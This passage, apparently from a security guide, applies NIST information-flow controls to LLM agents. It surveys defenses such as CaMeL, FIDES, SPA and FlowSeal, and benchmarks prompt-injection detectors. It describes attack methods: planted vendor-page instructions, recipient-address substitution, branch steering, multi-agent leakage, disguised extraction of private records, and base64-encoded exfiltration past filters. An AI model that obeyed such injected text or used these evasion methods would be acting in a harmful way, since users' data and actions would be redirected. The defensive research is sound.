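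The monitor checks each item in a result separately. In one example, a user asks the system to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from coworkers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The planner receives the coworkers' emails and can decide whether to notify the manager, but it receives only a numbered reference to the attacker's email.

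Wu and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the plan. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that agree on everything trusted and may differ in everything else. For any request q and any sequence of steps π,

P(π | q, Q₁) = P(π | q, Q₂).

The theorem covers the choice of steps but not the content those steps handle. The threat model also excludes attacks that make a tool or model unavailable. A failed step returns control to the planner, so an attacker who could cause failures might influence the plan.

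The researchers tested f-secure on a benchmark of injected instructions meant to cause direct harm or steal data. They simulated the tool outputs and treated all of them as untrusted. Attacks on a plain agent succeeded in 1.1 to 67.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the attack, but none succeeded against f-secure. The planner never received an injected instruction, so this result confirms that the monitor worked but shows little about harder cases. On ordinary tool-use tasks, f-secure usually matched or exceeded the plain agent's accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one benchmark fell from 80 to 60 percent.

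### The supply officer's request in CaMeL

CaMeL comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the privileged and quarantined models, but the privileged model writes a complete program before any data arrives. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that a custom interpreter then runs the program, which is in a restricted form of Python. For the supply officer, the program might look like this:

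```
report = search_files("pump seal readiness")
page = fetch(VENDOR_PAGE)
stock = query_inventory("pump seals")

needed = ask_quarantined(
    "By what date do the units need more seals?",
    [report, stock], Date)
arrival = ask_quarantined(
    "When would seals ordered today arrive?",
    [page], Date)

if arrival <= needed:
    show("The vendor can deliver in time.")
else:
    show("The vendor cannot deliver in time.")
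```

The privileged model writes this from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the officer's request. Its context contains S and U but never D, W or T. The interpreter fetches those three and stores them in variables. It then calls the quarantined model twice, once with the report and stock levels and once with the vendor's page, so D and W are never in the same window.

The planted line reaches the second of these calls. It might make the quarantined model return a false date, which would give the officer a wrong answer. It cannot cause an email to be sent, because the quarantined model has no email function and the program contains no code that sends email.

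Now suppose the officer asks the assistant to email the report's seal requirements to the sales contact listed on the vendor's page. The program has to include an email this time:

```
contact = ask_quarantined(
    "Find the sales contact's address.", [page], EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=contact, body=requirements)
```

Whoever altered the page can replace the contact's address with another. The system still follows the exact sequence of steps the officer requested, and the new address is in the correct format, but the requirements go to a stranger. The dual-LLM pattern does not prevent this, because its separation protects the choice of action but not the action's arguments.

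For such cases, CaMeL's interpreter also records where each variable's value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. Here it would find that the recipient came from a public page and the body from the readiness report, and it would block the email under the agency's first sample rule. If the body contained nothing protected, the agency could have the interpreter prompt the officer to approve the address. Willison notes the CaMeL paper's warning that people who receive too many such requests may begin to approve them without thinking.

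Different organizations could also run the models. Willison points out that reading a page for a date is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model on local hardware could do it. The agency could then keep D on its own machines while a commercial service wrote the plan. Those two contexts would be in separate security domains even on a strict reading of the glossary, because the two organizations would run them under different policies.

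All of this depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python because its exceptions and other dynamic features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditionals. In the officer's program, for example, a page with no delivery date might cause an error, so the contents of W would determine whether any error-handling code ran.

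### When the next step depends on the page

The officer might instead ask the assistant to follow the ordering instructions on the vendor's page. The privileged model cannot write a program to carry out instructions it has not read, but if the application shows it the page, the separation is lost. The planner in f-secure has the same problem because it never sees untrusted results.

CaMeL can handle choices that the privileged model foresees. For example, the program could email a backup supplier if the delivery date on the vendor's page is too late. Anyone who can change that date can then trigger the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. Control-flow integrity requires that only trusted information determine the plan, and the paper does not count branch steering as a violation because the attacker selects a branch that the plan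 already contains.

This program breaks the agency's stricter second sample rule because the page determines whether an email goes out. An assistant can therefore have control-flow integrity and still violate its AC-4 policy. To comply, the agency would have to keep emails out of branches that depend on public text, or authorize this one as an exception.

Separation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegates work to two others, and ran all three under CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

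The first two agents kept the database text away from their privileged models. The coordinating agent then sent the notification agent the request "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted user instruction, so its privileged model read the untrusted summary and added the outside email to its program. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

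Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction that the receiving agent's privileged model may read and a set of variables that it may not. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is a good example of what AC-4(21) could mean in a language-model system, because the agency can name the two types of information and point to the code that separates them.

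### Tasks lost to separation

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, but tests with newer models have found it considerably worse.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured task success with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. They removed 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, which left 112. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers had already added a full description of each tool's output format, because the privileged model has to write code for results it never sees.

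To test security, the researchers adapted AgentDojo to multiple agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9 percent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks adapted to the target might succeed.

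These experiments used no security policies, so the drawbacks they show come from separation alone. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL with and without policies on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They compared it with their own system, ELBA, in which the model writes programs that must pass a type checker before they run. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each setup completed when there was no attack.

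| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With so few tasks, a difference of one or two means little, but every model completed at least nine fewer tasks with CaMeL's policies turned on. An agency that wants to protect an action's arguments as well as the choice of action should expect a loss of this kind, though its size will depend on the policy. The two systems enforced different policies, so the table does not compare their designs alone.

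In the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, CaMeL was also much slower than defenses that only filter or rewrite prompts. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

Those extra calls let ELBA handle some requests that a fixed plan cannot. A sub-agent may read untrusted text and then choose its next step, but its privileges drop to those of the text's source. This resembles the rule Dongol analyzed, except that the agent that started the sub-agent keeps its own privileges as long as it does not read the result.

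Ordinary benchmark attacks all failed against both systems, even with policies off, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received an injected instruction, they replaced the sub-agent's entire prompt with the attacker's text. Between 16 and 42 percent of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. ELBA still completed 40 to 48 percent of the users' tasks with policies on.

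In the supply officer's case, a sub-agent that had read only the vendor's page could follow a link there to a delivery schedule, which the CaMeL program above does not do. It could not email the readiness figures, because it would have neither the report nor the privilege to send it.

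## Labels for source, sensitivity and trust

The records that CaMeL's interpreter keeps about each value are labels, which the NIST catalog calls security attributes. The supply officer's agency would need to give every item in the context window a confidentiality label for who may receive the item and an integrity label for how far the agency trusts the item's source.

### What the agency would label

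Under AC-4(1), the information, its source and its destination all carry labels. NIST counts the addresses in a firewall's rules as source and destination labels, so the address on an outgoing email would qualify. NIST expects the mechanism to respond to any flow that the policy does not explicitly allow, which suggests refusing text that arrives without a label.

Labels could be attached to whole documents, passages, messages or individual tokens. Whole documents are the easiest to label, because D already has its marking in the agency's file store. Retrieval often inserts only a passage, and the application then has to copy the document's label to it. Labels could also be attached to messages, such as a tool result, which agent software already handles as units. The code that assembles the text could even record the source of each token, but this would add little, because any token the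 model writes can depend on all the earlier ones.

| Control | What NIST requires | Likely object in a context window |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(1) | Flow decisions based on labels | A passage or tool result, the store or website it came from, and the recipient or screen it may reach |
| AC-4(6) | Flow decisions based on metadata | The record that code keeps with a message, such as its web address, sender and retrieval time |
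| AC-4(17) | Identification and authentication of source and destination | The service, application or person at each end of a transfer |
| AC-4(19) | Filters on metadata that crosses between domains | Metadata an outsider wrote, such as an email's subject line or a tool's description |
| AC-16 | Labels that stay attached to information | Documents, messages, the assembled window and anything the model writes |

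For AC-4(6), NIST tells organizations to consider whether metadata is accurate, whether anyone could have changed it, and how firmly it is bound to the data. The label "approved for agency use" on a vendor's web page is metadata, but the vendor wrote it. Under AC-4(19), metadata transferred between domains needs filtering as much as the data does. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook, but a third party may write them, and the application pastes them into the prompt so that the model can choose a tool.

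AC-16 requires that associations between labels and information be "made and retained with the information" and that changes to labels be audited, according to the text reproduced in *AC-16 Security and Privacy Attributes*. Open Security Architecture's annotated copy of the catalog notes that the discussion of binding moved to AC-16 from the withdrawn AC-4(18). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-16* lists records, files and buffers among the objects that can carry labels. A context window is presumably a buffer in this sense.

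Retaining the labels is the hard part. When the application joins S, U, D, W and T into one string, it loses their labels unless it stores them separately. The model's output is also new information, and it has no label.

### Labels in code and tags in the prompt

If a developer writes "the following text is untrusted" above the vendor's page, the model processes that label as more text. Whoever controls the page can add a line such as "end of untrusted text" and then write as if they were the agency's administrator.

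No wording in W can change a label that code holds outside the prompt, so such a label does not have this weakness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) puts labels in a separate metadata field on each message and each part of a tool result. A label on a list or record applies to everything inside it, so a developer can label a whole result at once or each field separately.

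AC-16 distinguishes marking from labeling. Marking, as Open Security Architecture quotes the control, attaches attributes in human-readable form for manual or procedural enforcement. A tag in a prompt is closer to marking, except that a language model, rather than a person, reads and applies it. I doubt that an assessor should accept such a tag alone as evidence for AC-4(1).

Labels can still help the model plan. Costa and colleagues describe a test in which the user wanted a password reset link from a mailbox, and the planner returned the wrong one because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Showing the model a copy of the labels would have helped, and doing so is harmless as long as the checks use the original labels.

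### A known source can send hostile text

When the assistant fetches W, an encrypted web connection can verify that the server belongs to the vendor. This would meet much of AC-4(17), but the planted line arrives over the same authenticated connection. NIST wants authentication here for attribution, so that investigators can reconstruct events and trace a violation to an organization or person. The enhancement does not imply that an identified source is safe.

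The same problem occurs inside the agency. A colleague's authenticated email may quote a stranger's message. The inventory tool may authenticate to the application and then return a product description that a supplier typed. The integrity label therefore has to reflect everyone who could have written the text, not just the system that delivered it. Costa and colleagues allow an item's integrity label to be the set of its possible writers.

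Authentication is still necessary, because otherwise an attacker could pose as the agency's file store and receive its high-integrity label. Authentication can also justify trusting part of a message. For instance, mail servers can check a sender's address, so code could label the address trusted and the body untrusted.

### How labels combine

If a value depends on several sources, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. In the notation of *SPA*, where each label is a pair (c, i),

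(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂).

The symbol ⊔ on the right denotes the lowest class at or above both confidentiality labels, as in Denning's lattice, and ⊓ denotes the highest integrity label at or below both. If the labels are sets of people, the permitted readers of a mixture are the people who may read every part, and its possible writers are the people who could have written at least one part.

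The context window is such a mixture. Suppose the agency treats its system prompt and the officer's request as public and trusted. The label of the window then changes as the application adds text:

| Text added | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| S and U | public | trusted |
| D, the readiness report | controlled | trusted |
| W, the vendor's page | controlled | untrusted |
| T, the inventory output | controlled | untrusted |

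Anything the model writes after reading W is therefore controlled and untrusted. The email requested in the planted line now fails on two grounds, because it would send controlled information outside the agency and because its content and recipient come from an untrusted context.

Suppose the officer then asks the assistant, in the same session, to email a colleague and move a meeting to three o'clock. The colleague is allowed to read the readiness report, so the email doesn't violate confidentiality. But the agency's second rule bars public web text from determining any email, and the context is untrusted, so the code refuses this email too, even though neither D nor W has anything to do with the meeting.

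Label creep occurs when a context's label grows more restrictive as text accumulates and never relaxes by itself, so that it eventually blocks actions unrelated to the restricted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that a context label "can quickly become too restrictive" when a system propagates labels through model calls.

In the officer's case, D is already in the window when the model requests W, the vendor's page. A web request sends information out, and the model could put a readiness figure into the address. A strict confidentiality rule would therefore block the request. The agency could avoid this by fetching W before D, or by having code supply a fixed address.

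### FIDES and the planner's label

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, limits creep by keeping restricted text out of the main context. Its planner is the software that manages the main model's conversation and passes on its requests. For the officer's question, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planner begins with S and U. Its context label is public and trusted.
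2. A tool returns W. Code compares the label of each part with the context label. Parts that would not raise it go into the conversation. The rest go into variables, and the model sees only their names.
3. The model asks for the delivery date in the variable that holds W. An isolated model with no tools reads W and answers. The answer goes into another variable, which takes the combined label of the planner's context and everything the isolated model read.
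4. If the main model has to see a value to choose its next step, it can inspect the variable. The contents then enter the conversation, and the context takes on their label.
5. When the main model requests a tool call, code replaces the variable names with their contents. It checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy, and runs the tool only if they pass.

D would go into a variable too, since it is more confidential than the starting context. (In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid text only for low integrity and relied on the policy checks for confidentiality.)

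Step 4 is the main difference from CaMeL. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* explains, a FIDES agent may read tool results while it plans, but doing so limits its later actions. For example, the agency could let the assistant read the vendor's ordering instructions, but the assistant could then no longer send email in that conversation.

The check in step 5 can treat a call and its arguments differently. A policy might require the decision to send an email and the choice of recipient to come from a trusted context, but allow the body to contain text from a web search. The agency's second rule is stricter because it also covers the body.

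Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows information to go only to people permitted to read it. The second policy would not prevent the planted line from triggering an email, but it would keep the readiness figures out of any email to a stranger.

FIDES does not track control dependence because its researchers believed that doing so would in practice forbid nearly every publicly visible tool call after the agent had used a tool that might read secrets.

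### What the checks cost in FIDES

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, mainly with GPT-4o, and compared it with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The labels and checks were enough to stop the attacks, and hiding text mainly affected how many tasks the agent could still complete. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

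| Environment | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often misused the variables, while the checks didn't lower the basic planner's completion rate, since the policy allowed many travel tools in untrusted contexts. With o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

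In many of the remaining failures, the policy blocked an action it was designed to block. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy forbids payments once the agent has read the file. Other failures were mistakes, as in one Slack task where the model lowered the context's integrity by requesting a list of channels it did not need.

The count of zero excludes attacks that only changed text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything, which makes these results look somewhat better than they otherwise would. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of tool calls, but an agency that treats the officer's screen as a sink would want to include those attacks.

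The researchers also labeled a field untrusted if AgentDojo had an attack that used it, but an agency has no such list of attacks. In one banking task, the agent was told to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The sender of a real payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger a password change without planting any text.

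Microsoft (2026) has since released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. FIDES puts both kinds of label on every piece of content and checks them before any sensitive tool runs. An agency could try AC-4(1) on an assistant without writing its own label-tracking code, but it would still have to assign the initial labels and write the policies.

### Labels that outlast a request

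FIDES attaches labels within one conversation, but an assistant with memory also needs them after the conversation ends. In the main example in *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent takes the account number from its memory.

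SPA is designed to keep Monday's label on that number. For each request, its planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker follows the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. In a conditional, both branches inherit the label of the condition, so the checker also covers the control dependence that FIDES leaves out. If any tool call would break the policy, SPA rejects the plan without telling the planner why, since the planner could otherwise keep trying until it found a plan that merely gets past the checker.

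After a successful run, SPA stores each result as a value, its label and a description. The planner writes the description before any outside data arrives, giving the value's format and what it represents. On Tuesday the planner reads only this description. It can add a step to the new plan that retrieves the value with its old label. The payment tool requires trusted input, so the checker rejects the payment. An isolated model cannot remove the label either, because its summary of untrusted text is also untrusted.

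This is a good example of retaining labels in storage and in processing under AC-16. It would also keep the untrusted label on a note the officer's assistant saved about the vendor's page.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five successive requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
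|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Writing the plan first stopped nearly every attack, so the label checks had few left to prevent. In the single-request test, the checks prevented four more attacks in 949 attacked runs, all in one banking task, and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The checker rejected the plan in about half of all runs, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input.

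The test probably understates the benefit of labels in memory. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack barely tests delayed attacks. Even when they turned label checks off and let later planners read the stored values directly, only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. Planting a plausible account number and waiting would be a much harder test.

SPA also has a mode that deals with hostile tool descriptions, the metadata problem under AC-4(19). In this mode, the planner never sees the descriptions of the installed tools. A model invents the tools the request seems to need, and another stage then matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and without label checks the agent completed only 14.1 percent of single-request tasks, so the mode is not yet practical.

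### Leaks that need no injection

An outsider can also obtain controlled information by disguising the request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tests three such methods on assistants that hold someone's private records. In one, the attacker shares a page with a blank section and invites the assistant to contribute. In another, the attacker lists true and false statements about a person and asks the assistant to delete the errors. The assistant writes nothing private, but the attacker can tell that the remaining statements are true. The third method splits the request between an email and a shared document, so that neither looks suspicious by itself.

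All three attacks worked well against defenses that rely on instructions to the model. They extracted between 43.8 and 75.6 percent of the private items even when a carefully written prompt told the assistant to verify identities and obtain consent. The attacks didn't look like requests for information, and the model followed its consent procedure only when it recognized such a request.

FlowSeal, the defense in the same paper, uses confidentiality labels that come from the data's origin. The owner or the underlying system registers each private record along with who may receive it. Code then handles every tool call:

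1. When the assistant reads something, the code compares it with the registered records and notes which ones the assistant has now seen.
2. When the assistant tries to write or share, the code looks up the destination. It allows trusted recipients and blocks those on a blacklist.
3. For an unknown recipient, it sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked".
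4. If the text is blocked, the assistant can ask the owner for permission.

With FlowSeal, the three attacks extracted between 0.5 and 2.3 percent of the items. The assistant completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent with the best prompt-based defense. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7 percent of the items from an assistant with another defense and none from one with FlowSeal.

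The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using the blank-section attack:

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No code at the tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Unknown recipients always blocked | 1.3% | 0% |
| Unknown recipients always allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The third row shows the result of a strict label rule when every recipient is unknown and no owner answers a request for permission. The rule prevents almost all leaks but makes the assistant useless, so FlowSeal's usefulness depends on the separate model's judgment. The paper's confidentiality theorem excludes cases where that model wrongly outputs "safe".

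This matters more for the officer's assistant than for the ones in the tests, because the paper excludes prompt injection. The separate model never sees the conversation, but it reads the proposed email, and the vendor's page could cause the assistant to include a sentence there addressed to that model.

FlowSeal was also reluctant to share when it should have. When owners were willing to consent, the assistant delivered only 32.7 percent of the requested items, compared with 61 percent or more under the other defenses, mostly because it asked for consent less often. (The paper describes FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model. This is a mistake, since FIDES checks each tool call in ordinary code.)

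### Who may change a label

When FlowSeal's separate model outputs "safe", text from a controlled context can go to an outsider. This is declassification, one of the two kinds of regrading. The other, endorsement, raises integrity, for instance when someone confirms that an address on the vendor's page is correct. Without regrading, label creep would eventually stop most useful work.

AC-4 gives trustworthy regrading as an example of enforcement, and AC-16(9) permits changes to labels only through regrading mechanisms that the organization has validated. The agency has to decide who controls these mechanisms, and different people should be responsible for raising and lowering labels.

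In its discussion of AC-4, NIST expects information owners or stewards to provide guidance at the enforcement points between systems with different policies. The office responsible for readiness reports should therefore decide what may be declassified from them. It might approve the release of a quantity and a delivery date in a purchase order, and code could then declassify only those two values. The officer's permission to read the report does not include authority to release it.

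Endorsement depends more on what the agency is about to do. A delivery date from the vendor's page may be good enough for a reminder on the officer's calendar but not for canceling another supplier's contract. The office responsible for the action is best placed to decide what evidence it needs. Often the safest solution is not to endorse the text at all. For example, code can take the vendor's address from the agency's contract records instead of from the page.

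The model should not make either decision about its own context. If the application asks the model whether W is trustworthy, the model computes its answer from a window that contains W, so the answer is untrusted under the propagation rule. If the application raised W's label based on that answer, the content of the vendor's page could influence the page's own label.

AC-3(3), on mandatory access control, supports the same conclusion. It bars a user or program with access to information from changing security labels or choosing the labels of new objects. NIST allows exceptions for subjects that the organization names explicitly, and says they should have only the privileges they need. A short program that releases two fields from a report could qualify, but a general-purpose model is a poor candidate when it has just read an untrusted web page.

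Allowing declassification only from a trusted context is a partial safeguard. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing only their trusted-action policy has this effect. Confidential information can still get out, but only through a request that no untrusted text has influenced, which can be presumed intentional. This would defeat the planted line, but it would not stop an officer who carelessly asks the assistant to send the whole report to the vendor.

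Some regrading is hard to see. FIDES lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, on the grounds that one bit can do little harm, though its own evaluation did not use this option. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. Several small answers can also together convey a larger value, as in the loop that copied the readiness percentage.

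A reviewer can search a program written in the LLMbda calculus for `endorse` to find every place where integrity rises. This suits AC-16's requirement to audit changes to labels. An agency using FIDES could keep a similar record by logging each value that a policy accepts because of its type.

### Labeling output by what influenced it

A system can also respond to label creep by assigning a less restrictive label in the first place, instead of regrading it later. When the officer asks to move the meeting, the model's request to send the email probably doesn't depend on D or W, and a system that could establish this might leave their labels off the request.

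Costa and colleagues describe two attempts. Siddiqui and colleagues look for a subset of the messages that produces nearly the same response, then regenerate the response from only that subset. In the meeting example, S and U would be enough, so the new email would be public and trusted. RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, uses the model's attention weights or another model's judgment to estimate which inputs mattered.

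An influence estimate can miss a source whose effect is small on average but decisive in one case, and an attacker has a strong incentive to look for such cases. A model acting as judge has to read the text it is judging, so a passage claiming that the vendor's page was irrelevant could mislead it.

Generating the response again is safer, because text that is no longer in the window cannot affect the new wording. But the choice of what to leave out still depends on everything that was in the window. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to request a price list from the vendor and to mark the email urgent if readiness is below 60 percent. If readiness is 75 percent, the email is the same with or without D, so the system drops D, labels the email public and sends it. If readiness is 55 percent, the word "urgent" depends on D, so the email keeps the controlled label and the system blocks it.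 A vendor who receives the email can then tell that readiness is at least 60 percent. Under the strict rule, the system would have blocked the email in both cases, and the vendor would have learned nothing.

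## Filtering text that enters or leaves the context

Labels record where text came from. AC-4 also provides for policy filters, which inspect the text itself. The supply officer's agency could filter the vendor's page before it enters the window and the outgoing email before it leaves.

### What a filter may check and do

Under AC-4(8), the agency names its filters and the flows they control. It also chooses whether the system blocks, strips, modifies or quarantines data "after a filter processing failure". Blocking would keep the vendor's whole page, W, out of the window. Stripping would remove the planted line and pass the rest, and modifying might replace the line with a notice that something is missing. Quarantining would hold the page until a person or another program had examined it.

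A "filter processing failure" could mean that the page failed the check, or that the check itself failed, for instance by timing out. NIST separates the two elsewhere. AC-4(29) defines an error as an anomalous action or unexpected termination of the filtering process, which is different from content that breaks the policy. AC-4(31) bars content that failed its checks from the receiving domain. The agency should specify what happens in both cases, because an assistant that carries on whenever a filter times out will let content through unchecked at busy times.

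The catalog's example filters, such as checks of field lengths or value ranges, are mostly easy to program. They suit structured data, like a form with a quantity field. NIST defines unstructured data as data with no structure, or whose structure "does not facilitate the development of rule sets" for judging how sensitive the information is. This includes images, audio and video, but also "textual objects that are based on written or printed languages".

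Most of the data in a context window is therefore of a kind for which NIST expects rules to be hard to write. AC-4(8) still applies, but a word list cannot filter an email as reliably as a range check filters a quantity field, because the model can express the same content without using the listed words.

### Encoded text and unsanctioned information

The officer's agency would have to add AC-4(4), which covers encrypted information, because it is not in the moderate baseline. The system could then decrypt the information, block it, end the session, or follow a procedure the agency defines.

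AC-4(4) also covers encoded data that the filters do not recognize, so its scope depends on the filter. Base64 is a common way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that searches only for plain words would not recognize a readiness figure in base64, but a filter that decodes base64 first would. No one can list every encoding that a model can write, so a more practical filter for outgoing email lists what may pass and rejects any long string that is not a word, a known part number or an address. Paraphrase probably falls outside AC-4(4), because the filter recognizes it as English even when it does not detect the meaning.

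AC-4(15) requires the system to examine information that crosses between security domains for "unsanctioned information" and to prohibit the transfer of any it finds. The readiness figures in an email to a stranger clearly qualify, because NIST's examples include information inappropriate for release from the source network.

The planted instruction is harder to classify as unsanctioned information. NIST's other examples are malicious code and executable code that could harm the destination, and no processor executes an English sentence. But the model may turn the sentence into a request to send email, which has much the same effect as running malicious code. The agency doesn't have to settle whether the instruction counts as code, because AC-4(15) lets the agency define "unsanctioned information", and its definition could include "text that asks an AI system to take an action".

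To apply AC-4(15) to prompt injection, the system would have to recognize injected instructions. This is difficult because a sentence used in an attack is harmless in a security bulletin that quotes it, and a vendor's page may legitimately tell customers how to order. AC-4(15) also calls for prohibiting the transfer of such text, and a detector that misses some injections cannot fully do that.

AC-4(25) is more modest, requiring the system to "minimize" problems such as the delivery of malicious content or the spillage of sensitive information by sanitizing data. Its discussion section defines sanitization as irreversibly removing or destroying data on a memory device or in hard copy, which fits the requirement poorly. That definition describes disposing of an old hard drive and probably came from MP-6, the media sanitization control that NIST lists as related. The agency would do better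 to follow the requirement itself and remove scripts, hidden elements and invisible characters from W before the application pastes it into the prompt.

### How well detectors find injections

A prompt-injection detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless and injected text. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The application flags anything above a threshold, often 0.5, and either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags harmless text more often. Some developers instead use a general-purpose model to judge whether a tool's output contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant.

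*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive. To collect harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with no model and no attacks. Some detectors flagged none of these outputs, while others flagged as many as 90 percent or more. PIGuard gave the maximum score to the message "Password updated." and would have stopped 60 percent of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present.

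Liu then set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of harmless text. For five of the detectors, the table shows the percentage of injections each one caught at that setting. BIPIA is an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
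| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |

A detector's good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on BIPIA tasks and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. That data also included most of the attack strings in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those strings no more often than the ones missing from its training data. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with the benchmarks, but it did include tool outputs with planted instructions. An agency should therefore test a detector on the agency's own tool outputs before relying on it. These benchmarks use fixed attacks, and detectors do worse against attackers who adapt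 to them, so the detection rates are upper bounds.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested detection with injections from real websites. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. Most of the injections came from pages a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97 percent of the injections in HTML pages but flagged 14 percent of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80 percent and flagged 4 percent of clean pages. A much smaller detector that the researchers trained on their own pairs caught 98 percent and flagged 1.4 percent of clean pages.

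The small detector's training and test pages came from the same process, which gave it the same advantage that PIGuard had on BIPIA. The researchers found candidate pages for the benchmark with an existing detector and a list of text patterns, and kept those that received at least four of six votes from three frontier models. The benchmark therefore omits injections that these methods could not recognize, so actual miss rates are probably higher.

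Chen and colleagues also gave the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the detection test. A model that can detect an injection may still follow it while doing another task, which is a good reason to run detection as a separate step.

Text about attacks is especially likely to cause false alarms, which would be a nuisance for an agency's security office. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a simple classifier flagged 51.9 percent of 2,386 harmless documents that quote or discuss attacks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3 percent, although it flagged none of Liu's harmless tool outputs. Adjusting the threshold may not be enough, since neither of two retuned detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) combined high detection with few false alarms across all types of text.

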